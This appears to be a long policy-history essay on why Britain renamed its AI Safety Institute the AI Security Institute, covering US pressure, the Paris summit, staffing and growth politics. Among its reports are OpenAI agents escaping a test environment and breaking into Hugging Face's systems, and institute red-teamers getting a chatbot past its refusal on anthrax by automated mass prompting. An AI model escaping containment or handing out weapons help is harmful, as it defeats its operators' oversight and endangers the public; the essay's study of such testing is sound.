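The instruction to test all models was less of a challenge to American companies than it sounds, because they were already giving the institute early access. The promise to look at models "wherever they come from" mainly extended its work to other companies. Kyle gave the instruction immediately after praising American companies for taking security risks seriously, and he had mentioned DeepSeek at the start of the speech, so his audience could reasonably have understood him to mean Chinese models above all. He also promised to share the results with allies, which was useful to Washington. Four months later, the US administration told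 its own centre to evaluate foreign systems.

The institute's research on loss of control is harder to explain by dependence on the United States. The institute would have been easier to present to sceptical Americans without this research, because the new administration's supporters often dismissed warnings about loss of control as alarmism.

But American officials had objected to regulation, censorship and what they saw as political bias. Scientific work on whether an AI system could evade its operators was none of these. If Kyle wanted the smallest change that might satisfy Washington, he could drop the word "safety" and disown research on bias while leaving the rest alone. A minister who gave no thought to Washington would also have kept the research, so its survival does not show whether Kyle made a limited concession or none. It shows only that he did not fully comply with a broad American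 attack on AI safety, if there was one.

### The agreements of 2025

If ministers expected a reward for the new name, the two agreements that Britain and the United States concluded later that year are the obvious places to look. The Economic Prosperity Deal of May 2025 reduced American tariffs on some British goods, including cars. In September, during Trump's state visit, the two governments signed the Technology Prosperity Deal, a non-binding memorandum on AI, quantum computing and nuclear energy. One of its aims was closer cooperation between the institute and CAISI, its renamed US counterpart, on measuring the capabilities of advanced models.

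The timing is consistent with the government wanting to remove irritants before it negotiated. However, Britain would have sought lower tariffs whatever its institute was called, and its negotiators had much larger concessions to offer, such as access to the British market for American beef and ethanol. The first deal was announced almost three months after the institute was renamed, so its terms cannot show whether anyone had brought up the old name.

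The institutes' cooperation is better evidence that the new name did no harm. The US administration, which had renamed its own safety institute, mentioned the British one in an agreement between the two countries. But it might have done so even if the British institute had kept its old name, since the Americans continued to work with the Canadian and Singaporean safety institutes through the international network.

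In December 2025 the United States suspended the Technology Prosperity Deal because it was dissatisfied with progress in the wider trade talks, particularly on British trade barriers such as food standards. The renaming may have improved relations on AI, but it did not protect Britain in a dispute over other issues.

### The interruption of 2026

In February 2025 an American company could decide for itself whether to show the institute a new model, but by the summer of 2026 it often had to take the White House into account as well. Constantin (2026), in *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI*, describes how the administration had begun to dictate which companies could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI. Britain's dependence on Washington and its dependence on American AI companies had largely merged, because the government that set Britain's trade terms could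 now also control the institute's access to models.

British ministers seemed confident at first. According to eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents*, Narayan told Parliament on 8 July that legislation might eventually form part of the government's approach, but that the institute already received recent frontier models before deployment. Later that month OpenAI disclosed that its agents had escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. On 4 September Onwurah wrote to Narayan to ask whether voluntary commitments were still sufficient (House of Commons, *AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026).

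The weakness of those commitments became obvious within days. Kelly (2026) reported on 9 September, in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, that Anthropic had released the model without giving it to the institute, the first time it had left the institute out of its pre-release tests. The company said that only a set of American organisations could use the model, and that it was working with the US government to widen access.

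Politico revealed the White House's request on 24 September, two days after Trump and Burnham met in New York. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, which advises the president on cyber security, according to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026). A senior American official said the US government wanted to make sure its own systems were secure before companies shared models with partners. The official explained the request by saying "Because they're American companies", and called it the policy for every new frontier model. If so, the policy did not stop the institute from getting early access to the original Mythos that spring.

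Cavanaugh and Camilleri count 17 days from Politico's report to the end of the restriction. They conclude that the institute can no longer take privileged access for granted, and recommend that it develop work that doesn't depend on seeing models early, such as supporting British companies that test AI systems.

This episode gives some idea of what an American demand looks like when it affects the institute's work. Journalists identified the office responsible, quoted its reasons and named a model that the institute had not received, and a British official confirmed the story within a day. The evidence about the 2025 name change includes nothing comparable. The comparison is imperfect, because the 2026 request went to two companies and had consequences outsiders could see, while one official could have mentioned a name to another without anyone else noticing. Even so, the comparison makes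 a formal order in 2025 less likely, since an order with real consequences would probably have become known in the following 22 months.

The American official objected to the order in which governments saw the models, not to the institute's name or purpose. If Kyle had hoped that the word "security" would protect the institute's access, he was mistaken. He may still have hoped for it, because in early 2025 he could not have known how Washington would use its control over American models.

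In December 2026 a minister openly gave dependence as a reason for British policy. On 6 December Jonathan Reynolds, the business secretary, rejected calls for a law requiring independent tests of frontier models (Business Quarter, *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing*, 2026). He told the BBC that it would be "counterproductive" to take a legal step that led to Britain losing access to the models (Faisal, *UK Rejects New Law to Slow Frontier AI*, 2026). Reynolds was worried about the whole country's use of the technology as well as the institute's tests, and he did not say that anyone in Washington had threatened to cut Britain off. He was describing anticipatory compliance, in which the government declined to legislate because it might lose access. His remarks make it more plausible that ministers reasoned the same way about the bill in February 2025. It is less clear that they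 reasoned this way about the institute's name, because nobody has publicly explained what Britain stood to lose by keeping it.

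## Shared professional ideas about security

When Kyle announced the new name, Hogarth said it described what the institute had been doing all along. If its staff already saw the most serious AI risks as security problems, ministers didn't need an American example or complaint to choose the word "security". In the normative explanation, people who moved between intelligence agencies, AI companies and the institute came to describe the work in the same terms, and ministers took the new name from that shared language. Their moves are easy to document, but it is harder to show that they settled on a common vocabulary or that Kyle took the name from them.

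### What the two words mean

In engineering, safety usually means protection from unintentional harm and security means protection from intentional harm, according to *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (2025). Preventing an aircraft part from failing is safety work, while searching passengers is security work. *AI Risk Management Should Incorporate Both Safety and Security* (Qi, Huang and colleagues, 2024) explains that diplomats kept the same distinction in nuclear policy, negotiating separately over accidents at nuclear sites and over people who might attack or misuse them. Many languages use one word for both ideas. The Center for AI Policy's *AI Safety Is Becoming AI Security* (2025) points out that Chinese uses *ānquán*, much as French uses *sécurité*.

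AI researchers have not agreed on how to define "safety" and "security". Some reserve "safety" for accidents, while others include deliberate attacks, and some security specialists treat safety as a branch of their own subject. Qi and colleagues suggest distinguishing the two by what needs protection. In their view, safety work protects people and their surroundings from the AI system, while security work protects the system from attackers.

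The table applies these usages to an AI model that helps a terrorist make a biological weapon.

| Usage | Safety | Security | The biological weapon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineers | Preventing accidents and other unintended harm | Preventing deliberate harm | Security, because the user intends harm |
| Qi and colleagues | Protecting the outside world from the system | Protecting the system from attackers | Safety, but getting past the model's safeguards is a security failure |
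| AI researchers who use "safety" broadly, and British ministers in 2023 | Preventing harm from AI, whether deliberate or accidental | Protecting AI systems from attack | Safety |
| National security officials | Preventing accidents | Protecting the country from attack and other grave threats | Security |

If the user in the example were instead an honest student who infected a laboratory after following the model's mistaken advice, an engineer would call it a safety failure. Either name could therefore accurately describe the same research, depending on the reader.

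Security specialists also judge risk by looking for the worst case, because an attacker looks for the weakest point and uses it every time. Engineers can often estimate how frequently a part will fail by accident, but average failure rates are of little use when someone is causing the failures deliberately. Qi and colleagues give the example of a fault that might occur by chance once in a million uses, but that an attacker who controls the conditions could trigger at will.

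The institute's researchers test safeguards by trying to break them. In May 2026 a reporter watched four of them ask a chatbot for help with making anthrax (The New York Times, *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*, 2026). It refused at first but complied after they used an algorithm to send it thousands of prompts. An ordinary user would probably have seen only the refusal. Security specialists would recognise this method as their own, which makes the normative explanation more plausible.

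Loss of control fits the new name less well because it needs no human attacker. An engineer would normally class it as a safety problem. Researchers sometimes borrow security methods to plan for a model that works against its operators, but the danger still comes from the system itself.

### Security officials at the institute from 2023

National security officials were involved before the institute had either name. The advisory board of its predecessor, the Frontier AI Taskforce, included Anne Keast-Butler of GCHQ and two government advisers, Matt Collins and Alex van Someren. Hogarth wrote in the Taskforce's September 2023 report that he had included them because several risks from frontier AI touched on national security.

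Of the other four members, Yoshua Bengio and Paul Christiano were AI researchers. Christiano had run a team at OpenAI working on alignment, the problem of making AI systems behave as people intend. Helen Stokes-Lampard was a family doctor who chaired the Academy of Medical Royal Colleges. Matt Clifford, an entrepreneur, was helping Sunak prepare the Bletchley summit.

The UK government had a practical reason to involve the security agencies. In the institute's founding paper, it argued that only governments could test AI for national security risks, because the testers needed very sensitive knowledge. TIME's *Inside the U.K.’s Bold Experiment in AI Safety* (2025), published a month before the renaming, describes AI researchers and national security officials running the tests together. Because the models ran on the companies' own computers, the testers did not enter classified information.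 Geoffrey Irving, the institute's chief scientist, explained that they could ask about a harmless virus instead, since a model that gave detailed advice on a harmless virus could do the same for a dangerous one.

The institute's links with security bodies grew under Labour while it still had its old name. On 25 November 2024 Pat McFadden, a senior Cabinet Office minister, announced the Laboratory for AI Security Research (LASR) at a NATO conference on cyber defence in London. *Government launches Laboratory for AI Security Research* (Markson, 2024) lists the AI Safety Institute among the laboratory's partners, along with GCHQ, Dstl and the National Cyber Security Centre, the government's technical authority on cyber security. McFadden said the laboratory would assess AI's impact on national security, and LASR (2024) quotes him on a "new AI arms race". So ministers were already using "AI security"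 more broadly than the government had defined it in 2023.

The institute's partnership with Dstl may also have been older than the press release implied. The UK government wrote in the release that the institute "will" work with the laboratory, but Kyle told Onwurah ten days later that the institute's scientists "collaborate closely" with Dstl, and Hogarth spoke of a "deepening" partnership with the national security community.

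The institute recruited its scientists mainly from AI companies, universities and AI safety organisations. Some of the Frontier AI Taskforce's early researchers had worked at DeepMind or Microsoft, and others at AI safety organisations such as Redwood Research. Irving had led teams at OpenAI and DeepMind, and Jade Leung, the chief technology officer, had led OpenAI's governance team. Intelligence and defence experience was more common elsewhere in the organisation. On its *About* page, the AI Security Institute mentions the national security community as a source of policy, operations and strategy staff, but not of technical staff. The New York Times lists intelligence agencies among the places employees came from, but gives no numbers.

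The two groups therefore worked together but had learned different vocabularies. Even some people who knew security well did not want to merge the terms. Heidy Khlaaf, who later criticised the institute's turn towards defence, had led Trail of Bits' cyber security work with the taskforce in 2023. Qi and colleagues cite an article of hers from that year that distinguished between AI alignment, system safety and security.

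### Hogarth's statement

In the UK government's press release, Hogarth said, "The Institute's focus from the start has been on security". The institute's early results show that this was a largely accurate description of its main research subjects. His first progress report began with the danger that AI could increase threats to cyber security and biosecurity.

It was less accurate about how Hogarth and his colleagues had described the work. In the Frontier AI Taskforce's report, Hogarth wrote about building the state's capacity "at the frontier of AI Safety" and giving researchers the resources to work on AI safety. He also brought in the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, to help develop tests of AI's social effects. In TIME's article, published 29 days before the renaming, he said, "Work on AI safety is a global public good".

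Hogarth could have believed both things, because most of the institute's security work also counted as safety work under the government's 2023 definitions. As chair, he would also naturally have used the institute's name. But nothing in his earlier remarks suggests that he found the word "safety" misleading or wanted to replace it.

A quotation in a government press release is also weak evidence of what the speaker would have said unprompted. The same release quotes Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, on testing AI "to ensure secure deployment". Given his company's emphasis on safety, he was probably adapting his words to the occasion, and Hogarth may have done the same.

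### Why not in 2023 or 2024?

Security professionals were advising the taskforce eight weeks before ministers launched it as the AI Safety Institute. Keast-Butler and Collins were still on the board in 2024, according to a progress report by the AI Security Institute. The institute had "safety" in its name while they were on the board, so something else must have changed before it was renamed in February 2025.

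Kyle wrote in his letter to Onwurah that the AI capabilities most relevant to national security had shown "a clear upward trend" over the previous 18 months. Growing evidence of this trend could have persuaded scientists and officials that security had become the most important part of the institute's work. This evidence is the best professional reason for changing the name in 2025 rather than 2023, but it would have been almost as strong a reason in December 2024 or April 2025.

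The launch of the Laboratory for AI Security Research in November 2024 would have been a natural occasion to rename the institute, which was one of the laboratory's partners. The minister at the launch, McFadden, was speaking to a defence audience about AI and national security, and he could have announced the new name then if security officials had been pressing for it. Ministers announced it 81 days later.

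Officials may have chosen the new name slightly before they announced it. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Ian Hogarth's declared outside interests* (2025) dates Hogarth's term as chair of the "AI Security Institute" from 10 February 2025, when the Paris summit opened. If officials had chosen the name by then, Vance's speech on 11 February cannot have prompted it. But they updated the page after Kyle's announcement, and may have applied the new name to a term that happened to begin that week. The term ran for exactly ten months, which suggests an ordinary reappointment.

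The normative explanation also does not easily account for the removal of "safety". If ministers had simply followed the language of the people around the institute, they could have called it the AI Safety and Security Institute. The founding paper had put both subjects within the institute's scope, and the people who ran it went on using both words. Shared ideas about security help explain why the word "security" was available and seemed reasonable to insiders, but not why ministers dropped "safety" or why they did so in that particular week.

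### What the staff said

No member of the institute's staff appears to have said publicly that they asked for the new name or opposed it. Hogarth's endorsement comes closest, but he did not say whose idea the name was. The institute added a note to Irving's essay *Why I joined AISI* that gives only the new name and the date of the change.

This silence is weak evidence either way, because civil servants rarely discuss ministers' decisions in public. Some staff may have welcomed a name that made it easier to work with intelligence agencies, and others may have worried that it would put off AI safety researchers. Internal messages or interviews with former staff would be better evidence, and the normative explanation would be much stronger if they showed that staff had proposed the name before the American election.

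Staff at the AI Security Institute kept using the word "safety" after the change of name. In a June 2026 job advertisement, *Director AISI*, the institute refers three times to "AI safety and security" and calls itself a leading institution in the "international AI safety ecosystem". Staff would be unlikely to have used the word to recruit their own director if they had considered it inaccurate or outdated.

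### Who leads the institute

The clearest sign of closer ties with the intelligence agencies came after the renaming, when Adam Beaumont, formerly GCHQ's chief AI officer, became interim director in September 2025. According to Transformer's *UK AISI hires ex-GCHQ AI chief as interim director*, his appointment seemed to cement the institute's focus on national security. Beaumont replaced Oliver Ilott, the founding director, who had come from the prime minister's private office.

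Beaumont arrived from GCHQ seven months after Kyle's announcement, so he cannot have brought the new name with him. The new name may instead have made an intelligence official seem a more obvious choice. His appointment could also simply reflect the contacts with GCHQ that had existed since 2023.

When officials advertised for a permanent director in June 2026, they described an organisation of about 200 people with two equal leaders. The director would be responsible for policy, national security and operations, and a chief research officer would be responsible for the science.

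UKTN's *AI Security Institute adds new executives to top team* (2026) reports that Henry de Zoete became director and Nate Burnikell chief strategy officer in August, while Beaumont returned to GCHQ. Neither new appointee was an intelligence official. Leung stepped down as chief technology officer at the end of September for personal reasons and became vice-chair of the institute and security adviser to the AI Taskforce, a new unit that directs the government's AI strategy. The Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026) says that she would continue to advise on "AI safety and security".

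| Person | Role at the institute | Earlier career |
|---|---|---|
| Ian Hogarth | Chair | Technology investor |
| Jade Leung | Chief technology officer until September 2026, then vice-chair | Head of OpenAI's governance team |
| Adam Beaumont | Interim director, September 2025 to August 2026 | GCHQ's chief AI officer |
| Henry de Zoete | Director from August 2026 | Technology entrepreneur and prime minister's adviser on AI |
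| Nate Burnikell | Chief strategy officer from August 2026 | Civil servant on COVID-19, supply chains and help for Ukrainian refugees |

De Zoete and Burnikell had both helped create the institute. De Zoete led the government's work to set it up and its work on the Bletchley summit, according to the UK government's *Henry De Zoete*. Burnikell was "Head of Safety" in the original taskforce and later led the institute's research and evaluation teams, according to the UK government's *Nate Burnikell*. Their appointments show that the security profession had not taken over the institute's leadership. Beaumont's departure does not show that ministers wanted less emphasis on security, because he had only ever been an interim director.

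Three months later, de Zoete and Burnikell signed the letter warning Burnham about loss of control, which most engineers would call a safety issue.

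## The Paris summit

The AI Action Summit in Paris, which ended three days before Kyle's speech in Munich, might explain why he changed the institute's name in the second week of February 2025. The views of security officials cannot explain the timing, because they had advised the institute since 2023.

The summit may have changed ministers' minds about the word "safety". They may instead have chosen the new name earlier and waited until after the summit to announce it. Or a political shift that began before the summit may have led to both the renaming and Britain's refusal to sign the closing declaration, in which case ministers would probably have renamed the institute even without the summit.

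### From Safety Summit to Action Summit

Governments dropped "safety" from the summits' title before Trump's election. Sunak hosted the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. South Korea and Britain hosted the second summit in May 2024, and the Australian government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024) leaves "safety" out of its name. France called the third the AI Action Summit, and India held an AI Impact Summit in February 2026.

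France also widened the agenda. The Council of the European Union's *Endorsement of the Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial intelligence* (2025) lists five topics: AI for the public interest, the future of work, innovation and culture, trust in AI, and global governance. Delegates at the first two summits had mostly discussed risks. In Paris, according to Computer Weekly's *AI Action Summit*, politicians and executives complained about red tape and promised hundreds of billions in investment.

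The change is clearest in what governments wrote about severe risks. The table compares the UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) with the copy of the Paris declaration published by the Prime Minister of Canada (2025).

| | Bletchley, November 2023 | Paris, February 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Supporters | 28 countries and the EU, including Britain and the United States | 58 countries, the EU and the African Union Commission, but not Britain or the United States |
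| Severe harm | "Serious, even catastrophic, harm", deliberate or unintentional | No reference |
| Loss of control | "Unintended issues of control" | No reference |
| Cyber-attacks and biology | Areas of special concern | No reference |
| Harms to society | Bias, privacy, disinformation | Inequality between countries, jobs, energy use, market concentration, information integrity |
| Safety | The main subject | One short paragraph, and the word "safe" in lists of desirable qualities |

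The governments in Paris commended the two earlier summits and still wrote that the benefits of AI depended on "advancing Trust and Safety", but they no longer described what could go wrong on a large scale. Gaia Marcus, director of the Ada Lovelace Institute, complained to Computer Weekly that they had failed to build on the earlier summits' safety commitments.

Canada and Singapore signed the declaration and kept the word "safety" in the names of their institutes. Their ministers had seen the same change that could have led a British minister to conclude that the word no longer meant much to other governments.

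### Vance's speech

JD Vance spoke for about 15 minutes on the morning of 11 February. He began by saying that he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety, according to the transcript in Roll Call's *Remarks* (2025). The Spectator's *Read* opens with his best-known line, that "the AI future is not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety".

He made four main points. First, he said that American AI would remain the world's gold standard and that the United States wanted to be other countries' preferred partner. Second, he warned that excessive regulation could kill the industry. Third, he said that AI had to stay free from ideological bias and that his government would not let anyone turn American AI into a tool for "authoritarian censorship". Fourth, he said that AI would create jobs. He invited other governments to follow the American model if it suited them.

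Kyle's announcement matched Vance's speech in two respects. First, Vance had discussed ideological bias and censorship together, and three days later Kyle said that the institute's scientists dealt with neither bias nor freedom of speech. Trump's January order had covered only ideological bias. Second, Vance treated security as a legitimate concern. LBC's *UK did not sign AI communique over ‘opportunity and security’ concerns* (2025) reports that he accused authoritarian regimes of using AI to undermine other countries' national security. If Kyle wanted to keep testing AI without using the word "safety", which Vance had mocked, he could have taken "security" from the same speech.

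But Republicans had complained about censorship long before Paris, so a British official could have drafted the disclaimer in January. Officials could also easily have added a sentence about free speech to a finished announcement on 12 February. Vance could therefore have influenced how Kyle presented the new name even if ministers had already chosen it.

### Britain's refusal to sign

Starmer did not go to Paris, and Kyle attended for Britain. A government spokesperson told the BBC that Britain agreed with much of the declaration, but that it offered too little "practical clarity on global governance" and did not "sufficiently address harder questions around national security" (*UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration*). Downing Street denied following the Americans, saying "This isn't about the US". Britain did sign other agreements at the summit, on sustainability and cyber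 security.

Ministers repeated the explanation for months in almost the same words. The science minister, Lord Vallance, gave it in a written answer on 26 February, and Twycross (2025), a culture minister, in a letter to another peer in July. Neither identified a passage that Britain had wanted to change. In April Baroness Kramer, a Liberal Democrat, asked Vallance which words the government had wanted to remove, and he offered to write to her with the details, as Parallel Parliament's *AI* (2025) records. The repetition shows that departments had agreed what to say, so the later statements add little evidence of the government's motives.

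Taken at face value, Britain's objection suggests that the government was not simply deferring to Washington. The United States gave no official reasons for refusing to sign, but Vance had attacked regulation, while Britain wanted the declaration to say more about security. The Law Gazette concluded that the two governments had refused "apparently for contrary reasons". Britain's complaint was also accurate, since the declaration contains nothing on national security.

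The declaration's gaps on security do not fully explain Britain's refusal to sign. The declaration was not binding, and governments often sign such texts when they agree with most of the contents. It covered only civil uses of AI, in line with previous summits, according to a note in Digital Watch's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025). Governments at Bletchley had named catastrophic misuse despite that limit, so Britain could fairly have asked for more. But Australia, Canada and New Zealand, which share intelligence with Britain and the United States in the Five Eyes alliance, all signed, so they evidently did not think the gaps were a reason to refuse.

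There were also signs of American influence. The Independent's *UK and US have refused to sign ‘inclusive’ AI declaration at summit* mentions earlier reports that Britain would not sign after the US raised concerns about the wording. Jeni Tennison of Connected by Data, a British non-profit, told Computer Weekly it was unclear whether the government objected to anything in particular or was "simply trying to stay on the good side of Trump". Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute also found it hard to see what ministers disagreed with. Full Fact's Andrew Dudfield warned that Britain was risking its reputation as a leader in safe AI.

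UKAI, a trade body for AI businesses, cautiously welcomed the decision, partly because it preserved opportunities to work with American partners. Its chief executive saw the same diplomatic benefit as Tennison, but approved of it.

Britain's stated reason may have been both sincere and convenient. By asking for more on security, it could refuse to sign the declaration alongside the United States without adopting Vance's arguments. The institute's new name had the same advantage, and many commentators therefore treated the refusal and the renaming as a single decision. *The UK's Contribution to Developing the International Governance of AI Safety* (Opinio Juris, 2025) describes both as part of a turn towards American priorities. Birtwistle, quoted in Say's *AI Safety Institute becomes AI Security Institute*, linked them as a move from "safety" towards "national security".

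### When ministers decided

British officials probably knew what was in the Paris declaration before Vance spoke. The European Commission had shown drafts to EU governments on 14, 21 and 31 January and submitted the final version on 4 February. By the evening of 6 February every member state had voted to endorse it, according to the Council of the European Union's *End of written procedure* (2025). Britain was outside this process, but Vallance said British officials had worked "incredibly closely" with the French team. Ministers could therefore have decided several days before the summit that the text was too weak on security.

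The earliest public report of the institute's new name appears to be an Axios story of 13 February, based on unnamed sources. Bloomberg Law was quoting a press release by 11:07 that night, London time. This timing proves only that ministers had chosen the name within about two and a half days of Vance's speech. They could have chosen it after hearing him, since choosing a name can take as little as an afternoon.

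The other measures in the announcement varied in how much preparation they needed:

- **The agreement with Anthropic.** The government and the company had to settle its terms, which almost certainly took longer than three days. But it was mainly about using AI in public services, and ministers could have announced it under either name.
- **The criminal misuse team.** In July 2025 the institute was advertising for someone to lead this work, according to UKTN's *AI Security Institute targets cybercrime in hiring push* (2025). Unless a first leader had already left, Kyle launched the team before it had one.
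- **The partnership with Dstl.** The two organisations may already have been working together, so this could have needed little more than a new description.
- **The institute's website.** Politico noticed that "societal impacts" had become "societal resilience" and that references to "unequal outcomes" had gone, as Transformer's *The AI Security era has begun* reports. Someone had thought about which subjects the institute should stop mentioning, but could have made the edits in a day.

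Together these suggest that officials had been planning an AI announcement for some weeks, but they do not show that the plan included a new name from the start. The only possible earlier sign of the new name, the official page that dates Hogarth's term as chair from 10 February, is inconclusive.

Kyle's remarks give some reason to think that Paris affected him. In an interview with The Times on the weekend before the summit, summarised by Transformer, he said that Labour would make the voluntary testing agreements compulsory and that he was confident Trump would not object. Vance then warned that America would not accept foreign governments "tightening the screws" on its technology companies. In Munich, a week after the interview, Kyle did not mention compulsory testing. But the government was promising legislation again in March, so he may have left the subject out only because it did not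 suit the occasion.

The word "safety" had also been losing support before the summit. Transformer called the renaming mostly an attempt to please Trump, but argued that the underlying shift began before he returned to office. Over the previous year, it had become clear that combining AI ethics with safety made it harder to agree on catastrophic risks, because Republicans would reject a whole package over one part they disliked. In 2024, while Biden was still president, a congressional committee passed a bipartisan bill to set up a Center for AI Advancement and Reliability, which would have become the US institute's name, according to MacKenzie in *UK Renames AI Institute Following Paris Summit*.

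This history makes it unlikely that the summit was the main cause of the renaming. Pat McFadden had already used "AI security" in the broad sense in November 2024. More plausibly, the UK's refusal to sign the summit declaration and the new name both came from ministers' wish to talk about AI as a matter of opportunity and national security. Paris may have hastened the decision and influenced the disclaimer about free speech. A January draft of the press release would show whether the decision to rename the institute came before the summit.

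### Why Munich

The Munich Security Conference opened on 14 February, a date its organisers had fixed long before. The three-day gap between Vance's speech and Kyle's is therefore weak evidence that the first led to the second. If ministers had chosen the name in January and wanted to announce it to a defence audience, they would also have announced it on 14 February.

The government could also have announced the new name in Paris, where many of the world's AI ministers had gathered. Kyle would then have dropped the word "safety" at a summit in a series that Britain had started to discuss AI safety, while also refusing to sign the host's declaration. He may have wanted to avoid that, or may not yet have decided on the name.

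Ministers who wanted to present AI as a national security issue had good reason to choose both the name and the venue. McFadden had likewise launched the Laboratory for AI Security Research at a NATO conference. The venue could have suggested the word "security", since a technology minister at a defence conference needs something to say about defence, but Kyle already had the criminal misuse team, the work with Dstl and the testing of foreign models to talk about.

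The Munich conference also gave Kyle an American audience. Vance was using it and the Paris summit to project Trump's forceful style of diplomacy, according to the Los Angeles Times' *JD Vance rails against ‘excessive’ AI regulation in rebuke to Europe* (2025). On the day of Kyle's announcement, Vance told the conference that European governments, including Britain's, were suppressing free speech. Journalists had received Kyle's press release the night before, so his disclaimer was not a reply to that speech, but his officials could have expected the subject to come up after what Vance had said in Paris.

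Kyle never used the refusal to justify the new name, though the UK government noted in its press release that he was speaking "just days after" the summit. He could have argued that Britain had just rejected a declaration because it neglected security, and was now giving security more prominence at home. He may have left this out to avoid prolonging the disagreement with France, or because officials had prepared the case for the new name before Britain refused to sign.

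## Ministers, economic growth and the power to rename

Kyle never cited the Paris declaration as a reason for the new name, but he talked about economic growth at length. He began his Munich speech with it, and officials put it in the title of the press release. The domestic explanation for the renaming therefore starts with growth. Labour had promised it to voters and expected much of it to come from AI. Ministers needed companies to invest in Britain and people to use their products, and they may have thought that the word "safety" in the institute's name made Britain seem nervous about AI. The technology secretary could change the name by himself at little expense, so even a small expected benefit might have been reason enough.

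### Growth and binding rules in Labour's programme

Kyle saw AI as a source of growth before he was in government. As shadow technology secretary, he hoped to raise productivity growth by 0.5% by helping businesses and public bodies use AI, according to Computer Weekly's *Labour will use AI to grow the economy by 0.5%*. He thought this could give the government an extra £72 billion of room in its budget within five years. In February 2024 he also promised a statutory code for AI companies, according to *Labour's plans for AI regulation in the King's speech* by the law firm Bird & Bird.

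Labour's 2024 manifesto, *Change*, puts its commitments on AI under "Driving innovation", in the chapter on economic growth. The party promised to support the AI industry, remove planning barriers to data centres and help regulators approve new technologies faster. In the same passage, it promised to "ensure the safe development and use of AI models" by regulating the companies with the most powerful ones.

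Ministers still presented safety rules as good for growth after the election. In a statement to the UK Parliament following the King's Speech of July 2024, they said the planned law would give the institute "a permanent remit to enhance the safety of AI" and support growth by ending uncertainty about regulation. In November a minister justified binding rules to the House of Lords by saying that trust was "a prerequisite for adopting AI", as Parallel Parliament's *Large Language Models and Generative AI (Communications and Digital Committee Report)* (2024) records.

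The emphasis had begun to change by December. Hersey (2024), in *UK's AI safety code won't be stricter when made law*, reported that Kyle had assured MPs the law would not make safety testing more demanding and would avoid "over-regulation". The next day Starmer published his targets for the parliament in the UK government's *Plan for Change* (2024). He called growth the government's "number one mission" and wrote of harnessing the "incredible potential" of AI.

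### The institute in the AI Opportunities Action Plan

If ministers had come to regard "safety" as an obstacle to growth, there should be some sign of it in the UK government's *AI Opportunities Action Plan* of 13 January 2025. Kyle had commissioned the plan the previous July from Matt Clifford, the entrepreneur who had sat on the Frontier AI Taskforce's advisory board. In it, Clifford estimated that wider use of AI could add £400 billion to the economy by 2030.

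He counted the institute among the national strengths the plan needed to be credible. He recommended that the government keep the institute attractive to "top AI safety researchers" and expand its research. He also argued that "regulation, safety and assurance have the power to drive innovation and economic growth". Kyle wrote in his foreword that Britain should lead on the opportunities of AI "as we have done on AI safety".

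Clifford called part of the institute's research "societal resilience". A month later, journalists noticed that this phrase had replaced "societal impacts" on the institute's website. At least one of the new terms was therefore in use in London before Trump took office.

Ministers accepted Clifford's recommendation on the institute in the UK government's *AI Opportunities Action Plan: government response* (2025), published the same day. They agreed to support the institute and said they intended to make it a statutory body. Kyle had told a Financial Times conference in November that the planned law would make it independent of his department, according to Tech Monitor. As late as 3 February 2025, ministers told Parliament that the law would "strengthen the role of the AI Safety Institute" (reproduced in Parallel Parliament, 2025).

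These documents make it hard to argue that the growth agenda was enough to cause the change. Ministers praised the institute's work on safety in the same documents that set out their plans for growth, 32 days before Kyle dropped the word from its name, and those plans did not change in the meantime. The documents don't rule out that a new name was already being planned, because officials normally use the existing one until a minister announces another.

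There is also little sign that the old name discouraged investors. In their response to Clifford, ministers counted more than £25 billion of private investment in new British data centres since July 2024. Companies announced all of it while the institute had "safety" in its name. Some companies might have promised more under another name, but a company choosing a data centre site has more reason to worry about electricity and planning permission.

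### Security as a condition of growth

In Munich, Kyle said that Britain rejected "the doomsayers and the pessimists" and that AI could "close the door on a decade of slow growth". He argued that none of this was possible unless the government dealt with the risks, because businesses would use AI only if they trusted it. "Security and innovation go hand in hand," he said. In the press release, the government promised that a revitalised institute would "boost public confidence in AI and drive its uptake across the economy". Kyle made the same argument more briefly in his written statement to Parliament. He began with the action plan, said its success depended on mitigating risks, and introduced the new name with the words "That is why".

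This is a good argument for having the institute, but not for renaming it. Testing by government scientists might reassure a hospital manager who worries about AI, whatever the institute is called. In November, ministers had used the same argument about trust to justify binding rules. Kyle did not mention those rules in February, when ministers used the argument to justify the new name.

He said that the new name matched public expectations, but he cited no survey, either in Munich or in his letter to Onwurah, to show that the public found "security" more reassuring than "safety". Labour's own choice of words suggests that ministers did not think voters disliked "safety". The party's mission on crime was "Take back our streets" in the manifesto but became "Safer streets" in the Plan for Change, ten weeks before the Munich speech.

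If the word "safety" was a problem, it was only in connection with AI, where many people associated it with predictions of disaster. The new name helped Kyle distance himself from the "doomsayers" while keeping research on the danger that worried them most, the loss of human control. That would be a domestic political motive, but one that has more to do with the government's image than with any measurable effect on investment.

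Some journalists saw the new name as part of the growth agenda. *UK's AI Safety Institute drops 'safety'*, an article in the trade publication Computing, described a Labour government making AI the engine of the economy, "now unburdened by those pesky ethics". It also placed the change in an international context, connecting the new name with Britain's refusal to sign the Paris declaration and suggesting that Britain might follow the United States towards lighter regulation.

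### The agreement with Anthropic

On 13 February, the day before his speech, Kyle signed the agreement with Anthropic that the press release announced. The UK government's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and Anthropic on AI opportunities* (2025) already uses the institute's new name. Unless officials changed the text afterwards, Anthropic knew about the new name before Kyle announced it.

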